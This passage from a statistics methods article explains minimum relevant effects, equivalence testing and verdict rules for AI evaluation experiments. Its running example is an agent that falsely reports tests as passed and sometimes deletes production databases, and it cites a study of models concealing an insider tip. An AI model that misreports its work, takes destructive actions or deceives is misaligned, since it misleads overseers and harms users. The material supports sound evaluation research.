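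Drug trials use a related value, the non-inferiority margin, when a new drug is cheaper or safer than an established one and only has to be nearly as effective. Suppose the established drug cures 20 percentage points more patients than a placebo does. If the new drug must preserve at least half of that benefit, the margin is 10 points.

### Relevant, detectable and expected effects

The minimum detectable effect depends on the design. At 80% power it is about 2.8 standard errors, or 18 points for the 60 coding tasks. Running 240 tasks would lower it to 9 points but would not change how much a 10-point rise in false reports matters.

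An experiment that can detect an effect may still be too small to show that the effect is relevant. If the true effect is 20 points, about 51 tasks are enough for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero. An 80% chance that the whole interval lies above 10 points takes about 204 tasks, because the true effect is only half as far from 10 as it is from zero. Riesthuis and Cribbie found that researchers often overlook this. Of 30 power analyses in the studies they reviewed, only 7 were for a minimum-effect test.

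The expected effect is the experimenter's prediction, perhaps from a pilot study, and it makes a poor minimum. If the experimenter expects an effect of 20 points and sets the minimum at 20, an intervention that works exactly as predicted will have an interval entirely above the minimum only about 2.5% of the time.

Several papers from 2026 report detectable effects next to their results. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether praise in a tool's description makes an agent more likely to choose it. On 11 development applications, single kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by 4 to 39 points. On three held-out applications, no single kind had a significant effect after correction for five tests. The detectable effects there were 16 to 26 points, so Wang gives these null results little weight. The correction tests the smallest of the five p-values at the 1% level,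 which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.4. The detectable effects then rise to about 20 to 32 points, which makes the null results even weaker evidence.

Wang also notes that the upper limit on a non-significant effect comes from the interval, not from the detectable effect. With the 60 coding tasks, an estimate of 10 points would have an interval of about −3 to +23. The data would be compatible with a true effect of 23 points, so it would be wrong to conclude that the effect is below the detectable 18. A significant result can also be smaller than the detectable effect. An estimate of 15 points would have an interval of 2 to 28, which excludes zero.

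Sorting effects by whether they exceed the detectable threshold is therefore misleading. Suppose the deadline sentence raised false reports by 19 points, a sentence about a tight budget raised them by 17, and the smallest detectable effect was 18 points for both. Calling only the deadline effect "detectable" would suggest a clear difference between two effects that are only 2 points apart. The experimenter needs an interval for the difference between the two effects to claim that the deadline sentence has the larger one.

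Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, made such a direct comparison. They trained small language models with an edit to the output of each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the text. A control arm used the same kind of edit in an arbitrary direction. Over eight random seeds, the main edit lowered prediction error by 0.0029 units, 1.6 times its detectable effect of 0.0018. The control raised the error by 0.0011 units, less than its detectable effect of about 0.0021. A paired test between the two edits found a difference of 0.0040 units (p = 0.0018), which comparing each edit with its own detectable effect would not have established. Basavaraj and Kumar calculated the detectable effects with a multiplier of 2.9 and describe them as approximate. The exact multiplier for eight seeds is about 3.3, so both detectable effects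 are somewhat too low.

Calculating the detectable effect is most useful before an experiment. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, a guide to measurement errors in research on models' internal activity, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) recommends computing power before spending money on runs. If the detectable effect is larger than the minimum relevant effect, the experiment will probably miss some effects that matter.

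### Conventional labels

Labels such as "small" and "medium" come from general benchmarks for standardized effects. For two proportions, the usual measure is Cohen's *h*:

h = 2 × arcsin(√risk in intervention arm) − 2 × arcsin(√risk in control arm)

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The deadline example, with risks of 45% and 25%, has an *h* of 0.42.

The deadline sentence also raises the share of runs in which the agent deletes a production database from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the share of reports with an unnecessary apology from 40% to 45%. The values of *h* are 0.09 and 0.10, so both effects are well below the threshold for "small". At 10,000 runs a month, the sentence causes 50 extra deletions and 500 extra apologies. The deletions matter more, but no formula that uses only the rates with and without the sentence can show this.

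### Ways of setting the value

**Costs of acting and not acting.** When the question is whether to change something, the minimum relevant effect is the point at which the change pays for itself:

minimum relevant effect = cost of acting per run / cost of one extra case

Suppose the deadline sentence makes the agent finish sooner, which saves \$2 per run, and a false report costs \$20 to find and repair. Removing the sentence is worthwhile if it prevents more than 2/20 = 0.10 false reports per run, so the minimum is 10 percentage points. If a false report could cost from \$10 to \$40, the minimum is between 5 and 20 points. The experimenter divides a one-off expense by the number of runs it covers. An automatic check that costs \$6,000 and covers 10,000 runs costs \$0.60 per run, which gives a minimum of 3 points if a false report costs \$20.

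**Expected events at deployment volume.** An organisation may know how many cases it can handle even if it can't put a price on each one. If the agent runs 10,000 times a month and staff can correct 1,200 extra false reports in that time, the minimum is 1,200/10,000, or 12 percentage points. With the same staff and 100,000 runs, it would be 1.2 points. If the cost rule also applies, the smaller of the two values is safer. For the deadline sentence at 10,000 runs, that is the cost rule's 10 points.

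The rate of false reports also changes for unimportant reasons, such as a developer rewording the prompt. If replacing the deadline sentence with each of five neutral sentences gave rates between 22% and 28%, an experimenter might ignore effects smaller than 6 points. Each rate must come from many runs, because with only 60 tasks, chance alone could make the rates of two identical prompts differ by about 8 points.

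The instability must also be measured on the same scale as the effect. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated identical runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash, 13.8% of verdicts changed. That would be the wrong figure to compare with a change in the overall rate, where changes in opposite directions cancel. Even a correct measure of instability does not measure harm. If the rate of false reports already varies by 30 points between wordings, a further 20-point rise still costs \$4 per run.

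**Development data.** An experimenter can measure a reference effect on tasks set aside for development and use a fixed share of it as the minimum relevant effect. This is useful when the outcome is a score and it isn't obvious how much each point matters. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent report a conclusion about a record, such as a security advisory, only after completing the necessary checks. Each task is scored 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100, depending on the strongest correct conclusion the agent reports. The system can also guide the agent towards checks that might support a stronger conclusion, and one of the paper's main questions is how much this guidance helps.

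On development tasks, Khosravi and Huo compared the system without guidance with a planner that already knew which sets of checks would succeed but still had to carry them out. The planner scored 30.79 points higher. They set the minimum effect of guidance at

max(5.0, 0.2 × 30.79) = 6.16 points

The rule sets the minimum relevant effect at one fifth of the gap, or at 5 points if the gap is below 25. A gain of 6.16 points is equivalent to a conclusion one level stronger on about 18% of tasks. Because the gap measured the room for improvement rather than the effect of guidance, a promising pilot result could not lower the minimum to a value that guidance was sure to exceed.

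In the main experiment, guidance raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 14.4 to 24.0 points across eight combinations of task type and budget. The lowest limit of any interval was 10.1, well above 6.16. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.6 to 3.1 points, and all eight intervals ended below 6.16. Khosravi and Huo had also considered an equivalence test, but its power was 0.708, short of the 0.8 they had required in advance, so they did not claim equivalence.

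Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, also set their margin at one fifth of a reference value. They asked language models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, and scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. The reference value was the average correlation on the tuning data for the best method of asking, which gave the model the exact test questions. One fifth of that gave a margin of 0.05. Blandfort and Pawar note that this margin preserves 80% of the reference effect, whereas margins in drug trials customarily preserve only about half.

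Predictions about the model itself scored 0.03 lower than predictions about AI agents in general, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage from asking about the model itself is probably smaller than the margin. Even a carefully derived margin is of limited use when there is too little data to tell whether an effect exceeds it. For example, a comparison of self-reports from frontier and smaller models had a much wider interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, and could not rule out an advantage more than three times the margin.

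A minimum set as a share of a reference effect depends on the size of that effect, even when each false report does the same harm. If an explicit order to report success raised false reports by 50 percentage points, a one-fifth share would give a minimum of 10 points. If the order raised them by only 5 points, the minimum would be 1 point. When the outcome is a risk difference, it is usually better to base the minimum on harm or the expected number of events.

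Reusing a minimum relevant effect from an earlier study saves work if that study justified the value for a similar behaviour and use. An effect that the study merely observed is a much weaker basis for the minimum, because smaller effects may also matter. For example, if a study found that deadlines raise false reports by 15 points, a 12-point rise may still do enough harm to matter.

For replications, the "small telescopes" approach sets the threshold at the effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. For the 60 coding tasks, this is about 1.5 standard errors, or 10 points. A replication estimate clearly below the threshold suggests that the original study was too small to detect such an effect reliably, but the effect may still be important.

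The experimenter can also set the value by asking experts. Before any runs, they might ask nine developers how large a rise in false reports would make them remove the deadline sentence. If the developers answered 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points, the median would be 10. The spread would be worth publishing too, because it shows how much the developers disagree.

### A rare grave behaviour and a common mild one

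The database deletions and the unnecessary apologies show which rules depend on consequences. In the table, removing the deadline sentence still costs \$2 per run, and the agent still runs 10,000 times a month. The other inputs are invented.

| Rule | Minimum for deletions (effect: +0.5 points) | Minimum for apologies (effect: +5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs: \$50,000 per deletion, \$0.05 per apology | 0.004 points: relevant | Above 100 points: never relevant |
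| Volume: at most 1 extra deletion or 2,000 extra apologies a month | 0.01 points: relevant | 20 points: not relevant |
| Instability across neutral wordings | 0.1 points: relevant | 6 points: not relevant |
| One fifth of a reference effect (2 and 30 points), floor of 5 | 5 points: not relevant | 6 points: not relevant |
| Precedent: 3 points from a study of another behaviour | 3 points: not relevant | 3 points: relevant |

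The borrowed value gives the worst result, because 50 extra deletions a month count as irrelevant while the apologies count as relevant. With a floor of 5 points, the deletions also count as irrelevant. Without the floor, the minimum relevant effect would be one fifth of the reference effect, or 0.4 points, and the deletions would count as relevant. The floor is reasonable for the scores that Khosravi and Huo used, but it would be dangerous for rare harms. The instability rule works here only if the experimenter can measure tiny rates accurately. Estimating a deletion rate of 0.1% to within about 0.06 points takes roughly 10,000 runs of each wording.

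A minimum relevant effect that reflects the harm may be far smaller than an experiment can detect. Detecting a rise in the deletion rate from 0.1% to 0.6% with 80% power takes about 2,200 pairs. With only 60 pairs, the intervention arm has a 70% chance of containing no deletions even if its true rate is 0.6%. Ruling out a rise of 0.01 percentage points takes about 30,000 independent pairs, even if the two arms agree in every pair.

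The experimenter should keep the minimum at 0.01 points and acknowledge that the test cannot show whether the effect is that large. If the minimum were raised until it was large enough for the test to detect, an undetected rise of 50 deletions a month would be treated as irrelevant. The experimenter could also count a more frequent warning sign, such as starting a deletion without asking for confirmation. This behaviour needs its own minimum and evidence that it leads to real deletions.

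### How researchers justify their values

Riesthuis and Cribbie reviewed how psychologists choose the smallest effect size of interest. They searched three databases in December 2024 for terms such as "minimum effect test" and "superiority test". Of 361 records, 42 articles qualified. These articles contained 48 experiments, 60 distinct threshold values and 288 tests.

| Justification for the value | Number of values (of 60) |
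|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Effect sizes in earlier research | 15 |
| Earlier research on what effect would matter | 12 |
| Conventional benchmarks | 6 |
| Subjective argument | 5 |
| Several approaches | 2 |
| Expert consensus | 1 |
| Small telescopes | 1 |
| Effect in the study being replicated | 1 |

Of the 60 values, 17 had no justification and another 26 relied on earlier effect sizes, benchmarks or subjective arguments, which Riesthuis and Cribbie advise against. Researchers set 44 values before the study and 6 afterwards, and the timing of the other 10 was unclear. Ten values had no stated scale. Some studies applied one value to as many as 30 tests without explaining why it suited all of them.

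The review is small, and one author coded all the articles while the second checked about a fifth of them. The search found only articles that used the chosen terms, so it probably missed studies that compared an interval with a threshold without naming the method. But Riesthuis and Cribbie cite another review that found the same problem, in which only 23 of 122 psychology studies that used equivalence tests justified their margin.

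### The objection that any line is arbitrary

The harm from false reports grows gradually, so a rise of 9.9 points is almost as harmful as one of 10.1, yet a 10-point threshold treats them differently. People who face different harms will also set different thresholds. On this view, a minimum relevant effect is useful for choosing a sample size, but decisions should rest on declared losses, meaning stated values for how bad each possible mistake would be.

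In the deadline example, the best estimate is that the sentence adds 20 false reports per 100 runs, which costs \$4 per run, while the sentence saves only \$2. A developer who has to decide today should remove it. The interval starts at 6.7 points, below the minimum of 10, but that doesn't change the decision if the losses are proportional to the number of false reports and the developer has no other information. Keeping the sentence until the whole interval lies above 10 could lose the developer about \$2 per run.

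*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes tests of how models handle quoted, embedded or conflicting instructions. Reynolds argues that readers who combine the results with their own utilities or deployment base rates are putting them to a new use, which requires an explicit decision context and its own evidence. The same caution applies to reusing a minimum relevant effect. The 10 points for the deadline sentence come from one team's costs, and a hospital using the same agent would need a different value.

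One reply to the objection is that the losses declared in the deadline example determine a minimum, since \$2 divided by \$20 is 10 points. Another is that if researchers refuse to set a minimum, zero tends to become the default, and effects rarely start to matter at zero. Riesthuis and Cribbie accept that the minimum will always be approximate and will differ between contexts. They think it is more important that researchers give reasons for it, because others can then dispute and improve those reasons.

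Setting the minimum relevant effect in advance also prevents the experimenter from choosing a convenient value later. Someone who wanted a positive result could see the interval of 6.7 to 33.3 points and then set the minimum at 5, just below the interval.

The objection is most convincing when a particular organisation is making the decision, because it can state its losses and use the estimate directly. A published causal claim has many readers with different losses, and none of them can check a threshold the researcher never stated. For such a claim, the researcher should fix a minimum, show how it was calculated and publish the full interval so readers can apply their own values. If the costs are uncertain, the researcher should also give the result for each plausible minimum. The deadline interval lies entirely above 5 points but includes 10 and 20, so the conclusion depends on whether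 a false report costs \$40, \$20 or \$10.

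## From the interval to a verdict

When the experimenter has fixed a minimum relevant effect, the verdict depends on where the interval lies relative to zero and to that minimum. Values outside the interval are ruled out, and values inside it remain possible. With a minimum of 10 points in either direction, each limit can fall below −10, between −10 and zero, between zero and +10, or above +10. This gives ten possible positions:

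| Lower limit | Upper limit | Example (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above +10 | Above +10 | 13 to 31 | Relevant increase shown |
| 0 to +10 | Above +10 | 6.7 to 33.3 (deadline example) | Increase shown, relevance open |
| 0 to +10 | 0 to +10 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Increase shown, but too small to matter |
| −10 to 0 | 0 to +10 | −4 to 6 | Equivalence: no relevant effect in either direction |
| −10 to 0 | Above +10 | −3 to 23 | Unresolved, except that a relevant decrease is ruled out |
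| Below −10 | Above +10 | −15 to 18 | Unresolved |
| Below −10 | 0 to +10 | −17 to 4 | Relevant increase ruled out, relevant decrease open |
| Below −10 | −10 to 0 | −24 to −3 | Effect in the opposite direction, relevance open |
| −10 to 0 | −10 to 0 | −7 to −1 | Effect in the opposite direction, but too small to matter |
| Below −10 | Below −10 | −30 to −12 | Relevant effect in the opposite direction |

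If a limit of the interval is exactly zero or exactly the minimum, that value is not ruled out. The minimum can differ for increases and decreases. If a fall of 3 points in false reports would be enough to matter, −3 replaces −10 throughout the table.

Drawing several conclusions from one 95% interval requires no correction for multiple comparisons. The interval contains the true effect in 95% of experiments, and when it does, every claim it rules out is false, so at least 95% of experiments lead to no wrong conclusion. A correction is needed when a study has several intervals.

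### Strict and lenient rules

Two rules for claiming a relevant increase are common. The strict rule requires the interval's lower limit to exceed the minimum relevant effect. The lenient rule requires only that the estimate reach the minimum and that the interval exclude zero. In the deadline example, the estimate is 20 points and the lower limit is 6.7, so with a minimum of 10 points the result passes the lenient rule but fails the strict one.

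The two rules differ most when the true effect is close to the minimum. The following chances of passing use the normal approximation and keep the variance of *d* at 0.26:

| True effect | Strict, 60 tasks | Lenient, 60 tasks | Strict, 240 tasks | Lenient, 240 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.3% | 12% | under 0.1% | 6% |
| 10 points | 2.5% | 33% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 15 points | 12% | 63% | 33% | 94% |
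| 20 points | 33% | 86% | 86% | 99.9% |

If the true effect is exactly 10 points, the lower limit exceeds 10 only when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which happens in 2.5% of experiments, regardless of size. The estimate is above 10 about half the time. With 240 tasks, the interval around any estimate above 10 also excludes zero, so half of experiments pass the lenient rule. With 60 tasks, the interval excludes zero only if the estimate is above 12.9, so only a third pass. The passing estimates with 60 tasks average about 17 points, compared with the true effect of 10.

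The strict rule is a one-sided test, at the 2.5% level, of the hypothesis that the effect is no larger than the minimum. In the deadline example, about 8% of the bootstrap replicates are at or below 10 points, so the test does not reject that hypothesis. A pass under the lenient rule supports the weaker claim that there is an effect and that the best estimate of it is large enough to matter. That can be enough for a developer whose losses are proportional to the number of false reports, but not for a researcher who wants to claim that the effect is at least 10 points.

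The rules led to different verdicts in *More Context, Same Budget* (Nguy, 2026), which compared two ways of retrieving text for a language model with limited space. One kept taking the highest-ranked items, while the other reserved some of the space for items linked to those it had already chosen. The test counted how often each system retrieved all the required evidence for 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need evidence from more than one passage. No model answered the questions. Nguy set a margin of 3 points in advance and applied the strict rule to limits adjusted for multiple comparisons.

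Following links raised the rate from 34.5% to 58.3%, a difference of 23.8 points with an interval from 22.7 to 24.9. The adjusted lower limit was 22.4, so the result passed easily. On the 1,487 questions that compare two subjects, the gain was only 4.2 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 6.3 and an adjusted lower limit of 1.8. The lenient rule would have counted this as a relevant gain, but Nguy classified it as inconclusive under the strict rule. If the true gain is 4.2 points, a test would need about 10,000 such questions to have an 80% chance of an unadjusted lower limit above 3 points.

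The gain in a separate subgroup of only ten questions was 30 points, compared with 23.8 overall, but its interval ran from 0 to 60, so the result fails both rules.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) proposes the strict rule for auditing decisions that involved an AI model. An auditor changes part of the input and checks whether the decision changes. The finding counts only if the interval excludes zero and its lower limit exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. If the threshold is positive and both conditions use the same interval, the first condition is redundant. The auditor must also have fixed the procedure before seeing the results and kept the raw responses.

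Their reanalysis of 50 approve-or-decline cases shows why that condition is needed. Llama 3.3 70B approved 23 cases, and GPT-OSS 120B, one of the replacements its host recommends, approved 6. Eighteen decisions changed from approval to refusal and one changed the other way. The paired formula gives a fall of 34 points, with an interval from about 20 to 48, so the fall would exceed a 10-point threshold. But Ku and Siddiqui chose the comparison after the data existed, and the two models ran with different output limits. They therefore present the result as a description, not a finding under their rule.

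Both papers use "inconclusive" for a result that fails the strict rule, so the label covers several rows of the table. With a minimum of 10 points, an interval from 0.2 to 1.8 fails the rule but shows that the effect is too small to matter. For a reader deciding whether to collect more data, "too small to matter" is a more useful verdict than "inconclusive".

### Verdicts for the deadline example

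The verdict on the deadline sentence depends on both the minimum and the choice of block. If the 60 tasks come from 12 families with an ICC of 0.3, the interval is wider:

| Blocks and interval | Interval (points) | Minimum of 5 points | Minimum of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, percentile | 6.7 to 33.3 | Relevant increase shown | Increase shown, relevance open |
| 12 families, percentile | 1.7 to 38.3 | Increase shown, relevance open | Increase shown, relevance open |
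| 12 families, t | −1.5 to 41.5 | Unresolved, relevant decrease ruled out | Unresolved, relevant decrease ruled out |

If the minimum relevant effect is 10 points, the data do not settle whether the effect is relevant with either kind of block. If it is 5 points, the strict verdict is positive when the tasks are treated as unrelated, but not when they are grouped into families. The family rows apply to a claim about coding tasks in general, so an experimenter who treated the tasks as unrelated would report a relevant effect that the data do not establish. With only 12 blocks, the t interval is the safer of the two intervals, and it includes zero.

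### Blocks needed to exceed a threshold

Let Δ be the true effect, M the minimum relevant effect and SE the standard error. The strict rule passes if

estimate − 1.96 × SE > M

In 80% of experiments, the estimate is above Δ − 0.84 × SE. The chance of passing is therefore 80% when

Δ − 0.84 × SE = M + 1.96 × SE, or SE = (Δ − M)/2.80

Since SE = √(variance of d / n), this gives

n = 2.80² × variance of d / (Δ − M)²

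For the deadline example, with a variance of 0.26 and a true effect of 20 points, showing that the effect exceeds zero takes 7.85 × 0.26/0.20² = 51 tasks. Showing that it exceeds 10 points takes 7.85 × 0.26/0.10² = 204 tasks.

| True effect | Tasks to show an effect above zero | Tasks to show an effect above 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 142 | about 5,100 |
| 15 points | 91 | 816 |
| 20 points | 51 | 204 |
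| 30 points | 23 | 51 |

The lenient rule also needs about 51 tasks when the true effect is 20 points, because excluding zero is then the harder of its two requirements. The lower task count is attractive when runs are expensive, but it comes from testing a weaker claim.

If the tasks come in families of five with an ICC of 0.3, the required number of tasks is multiplied by the design effect, 2.2. The experimenter would need about 23 families to show an effect above zero and 90 to show one above 10 points, plus one or two more because the t interval is slightly wider. If the true effect equals the minimum, no number of blocks is enough, because the strict rule then passes only 2.5% of the time.

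### Equivalence and non-inferiority

An interval that includes zero does not show that an intervention has no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that a non-significant result may mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. To claim that an effect is negligible, the experimenter has to rule out effects large enough to matter.

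The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. With margins of ±10 points, one test asks whether the data reject an effect of +10 or more, and the other whether they reject an effect of −10 or less:

(10 − estimate)/SE > 1.645

(estimate + 10)/SE > 1.645

The experimenter claims equivalence only if both tests reject. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (Lakens, Scheel and Isager, 2018) describes the procedure as checking whether the observed effect would be surprisingly small if the true effect were at least as large as the smallest effect of interest.

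The value 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Both tests reject exactly when an interval of 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate lies within the margins. Such an interval contains the true effect 90% of the time, which is why a 5% equivalence test uses a 90% interval. In the bootstrap, its limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the replicates. Running two tests needs no correction, because a claim of equivalence requires both to reject. If the true effect is +10, the upper test rejects at most 5% of the time. Requiring the lower test to reject as well cannot make a false claim of equivalence more common.

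TOST entered drug research as an alternative to a flawed method that Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, calls the power approach. In studies of whether two formulations of a drug deliver the same amount to the body, statisticians commonly tested for a difference at the 5% level and, if they found none, checked that the test had an estimated power of 80%.

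The power approach can err in both directions. Suppose the margin is 10 points. If the standard error is 3.5 points, the power to detect a 10-point effect is just over 80%. An estimate of 6.5 points is not significant, so the power approach would declare equivalence, even though the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 12.3 and includes 10. If the standard error is 1 point, an estimate of 2.5 points is significant, so the power approach would not declare equivalence, even though the 90% interval of 0.9 to 4.1 is well inside the margins. More precise data can therefore make the power approach less likely to declare equivalence when the effect is small.

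Unsupported claims of no effect are still common. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, reanalysed the estimates behind 135 such claims in 81 articles from five leading economics journals. Between 37% and 63% of the estimates, depending on the analysis, could not rule out effects larger than conventional "small" benchmarks. The 62 researchers surveyed gave median predictions of 35% to 38% for this failure rate, about three times what they considered acceptable.

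Equivalence takes a lot of data. Suppose a sentence has no effect on false reports but, as in the deadline example, 30% of pairs are discordant. With 60 tasks, the 90% interval extends 11.6 points either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit within ±10 whatever the estimate is. An 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about 257 tasks:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.30/0.10² = 257

The multiplier is 1.28 instead of 0.84 because the estimate can be too high or too low. If the sentence raises false reports by 5 points, which is still within the margin, the number rises to about 740.

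Shkolnikov set a stricter standard in the study of deceptive answers by requiring the whole 95% interval to lie within ±0.05. This standard, a test at the 2.5% level, would raise the number of tasks needed from 257 to 315 with the figures above. The bootstrap resampled whole scenarios, keeping the paired conditions together.

One of the experiments tested whether a goal and a motive are enough to make a model conceal an insider tip. In one condition, the prompt gave the trading system the goal of keeping its gains and stated that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. In another, the prompt also spelled out the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, whereas the two conditions should have been equivalent if the models derived the tactic from the goal. When the models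 reasoned before answering, and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before its first statement of an answer, the gaps were about 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

Failing an equivalence test does not by itself establish a difference, because a wide interval also fails. Claiming that the two conditions differ by a relevant amount requires an interval entirely beyond the margin, as in the strict rule. With a margin of 5 points, gaps of this size allow much more estimation error than a gap of 6 or 7 points would.

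The margin applies to a preference score, which is the probability of the deceptive answer divided by the combined probability of the deceptive and truthful answers. This score differs from the share of runs in which the model deceives. At temperature zero, a shift in the score from 0.48 to 0.52 is inside the margin but changes the answer in every run, while a shift from 0.10 to 0.30 changes the answer in none. An experimenter who cares about the rate of deceptive answers would need a separate margin for that rate.

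If only an increase would do harm, the experimenter can drop the test against −10 and check only whether the upper limit is below +10. This **non-inferiority test** suits a developer who wants to add a deadline sentence to save time and has to show that it does not raise false reports by a relevant amount. If the true effect is zero, the experimenter needs about 185 tasks for an 80% chance of passing the test with the upper limit of a 90% interval. Drug trials usually use the upper limit of a 95% interval, which would require about 235 tasks.

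Khosravi and Huo's results for their smaller model had this form, since every interval ended below the minimum.

**Testing all three possibilities.** *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) combines these methods in a procedure that tests whether the effect is below the lower margin, between the margins or above the upper one. Fitzgerald argues that the overall error rate stays controlled because only one of the three can be true, and advises against adding an ordinary test against zero, which would either reduce power or weaken control of the error rate. Reading every verdict from one 95% interval keeps the error rate controlled but reduces power, so showing equivalence takes 315 tasks instead of the 257 needed with a 90% interval. An experimenter whose main aim is to show equivalence should specify the 90% interval in advance.

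### Equivalence from few disagreements

A narrow bootstrap interval can suggest equivalence when few pairs disagree. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models 72 programming tasks and ran a quick check on each answer. When an answer failed, one policy asked for a new answer (redraw) and another showed the model its error and asked for a correction (repair). Rykhtik stated in advance that a difference of 10 points would be meaningful.

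| Model and comparison | Tasks improved / worsened | Difference (points) | Bootstrap interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith, redraw against single answer | 6 / 0 | +8.3 | 2.8 to 15.3 | 3.1% |
| Gemma, redraw against single answer | 5 / 0 | +6.9 | 1.4 to 13.9 | 6.3% |
| Ornith, repair against redraw | 0 / 5 | −6.9 | −12.5 to −1.4 | 6.3% |
| Gemma, repair against redraw | 3 / 2 | +1.4 | −4.2 to 8.3 | 100% |

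Based on the bootstrap intervals alone, three comparisons would show an effect of open relevance and Gemma's last comparison would show equivalence, but Rykhtik claims neither result. None of the exact tests was significant after correction for the four comparisons, and the wider intervals added after review all included zero, +10 and −10 points. For Gemma's last comparison, the wider interval runs from −29.3 to +31.5 points.

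Those intervals are extremely cautious. They divide the 5% error rate among 24 calculations and then combine the worst cases. For Ornith's redraw comparison, the lower limit is −23.9 points, even though no task got worse. A simpler calculation also does not establish equivalence for Gemma. Repair and redraw gave different outcomes on 5 of 72 tasks, and an exact 95% interval for that share reaches about 15%. If nearly all such tasks in the population favoured the same policy, the effect could exceed 10 points. The observed split of 3 to 2 makes that unlikely, but five tasks are a weak basis for ruling it out. Each policy also had only one run per task. Rykhtik's decision not to claim equivalence was reasonable, although the wide intervals overstate the uncertainty.

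### The objection that verdicts discard information

A verdict reduces an interval to a few words, and some statisticians would prefer to report only the interval. Verdicts can differ between nearly identical datasets and be the same for very different ones. If the minimum relevant effect is 10 points, neither an interval of 1 to 60 nor one of 9 to 12 settles whether the effect is relevant, although the second estimates it far more precisely. A list of verdicts can also lead readers to draw false comparisons between effects, as can sorting effects by whether they are detectable.

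These are good reasons to publish the estimate and the interval with every verdict, but weaker reasons to omit the verdict, because authors and readers will draw conclusions anyway. Fitzgerald found that 73% of a wider set of 279 claims of no effect in economics abstracts did not mention statistical significance, the size of the effect or a lack of evidence. A verdict based on a threshold fixed in advance is easier to check than such a claim, and it limits what the author can conclude. Without the 3-point margin, Nguy could have presented the 4.2-point gain as a smaller success.

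The interval's lower limit preserves much of the information. In the deadline example, with tasks as blocks, the strict verdict is positive for any minimum relevant effect below 6.7 points, so readers can apply their own minimum.

### A Bayesian region of practical equivalence

Bayesian analysis replaces the verdict with a probability for each range of effects. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each effect is before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The values between −10 and +10 points form the region of practical equivalence, and the analyst calculates how much of the posterior lies below, inside and above this region. With a posterior, unlike a confidence interval, the analyst can make statements such as "there is a 90% probability that the effect exceeds 10 points", if the prior and the model of the data are acceptable.

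For the deadline example, a flat prior treats all effects as equally plausible. A sceptical prior might centre on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes effects above 20 unlikely. With a normal approximation, the probability that the deadline sentence raises false reports by more than 10 points is:

| Prior | Tasks as blocks | Families as blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94% | 85% |
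| Sceptical | 76% | 51% |

The analyst can still turn the posterior into a verdict, for example by claiming relevance only if its central 95% lies entirely above 10 points. With a flat prior, that range is about 7 to 33 points for unrelated tasks, so the verdict is the same as under the strict rule. Fitzgerald cites simulations in which Bayesian and conventional equivalence tests reached fairly similar conclusions, and others in which the Bayesian tests had more power.

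The Bayesian method still requires choosing a minimum and the right blocks, and it also requires a prior. It does not guarantee that the rate of false claims of relevance stays below 2.5% when the true effect equals the minimum. The strict rule is therefore easier to defend for a published claim, whose readers may disagree about the prior, but the posterior is more useful for a decision because it can be combined directly with costs. With the sceptical prior and families as blocks, the posterior mean is 10.2 points. At \$20 per false report, the deadline sentence would cost about \$2.05 per run and save \$2.00, so the developer would have little reason to prefer either prompt until more families of tasks had been tested.

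## Fixing the plan and reporting the result

The verdict depends on the minimum relevant effect, the block and the type of interval, so an experimenter who chooses these after seeing the data can pick the ones that give the verdict they want. Preregistration prevents this by having the experimenter publish a time-stamped plan before collecting any outcomes.

### What the plan fixes

| Item | Entry for the deadline example | Freedom it removes |
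|---|---|---|
| Estimand (the quantity to estimate) | Average risk difference over coding tasks of this kind, each task with equal weight | Reporting the subgroup or scale with the largest effect |
| Block | The task, or the template family if tasks share templates | Choosing the unit that gives the narrowest interval |
| Arms | Full text of both prompts, model version, sampling settings, tools | Trying prompts or models until one shows an effect |
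| Exclusions and retries | Rerun both members of a pair after a network failure; give crashes their own score | Dropping or repeating unwelcome runs |
| Outcome rule | A final report claims that tests passed when the agent never ran them | Redefining a false report after reading the runs |
| Replicates and seed | 100,000 replicates, seed 1 | Repeating the bootstrap until a limit crosses the threshold |
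| Interval type | 95% percentile interval | Switching to a more favourable interval |
| Minimum relevant effect | 10 points, from \$2 saved per run and \$20 per false report | Setting the threshold just below the interval |
| Verdict rule | Strict: the lower limit must exceed 10 points | Accepting an estimate above 10 when the limit falls short |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 60 tasks, with no earlier analysis | Adding tasks until the interval excludes zero |

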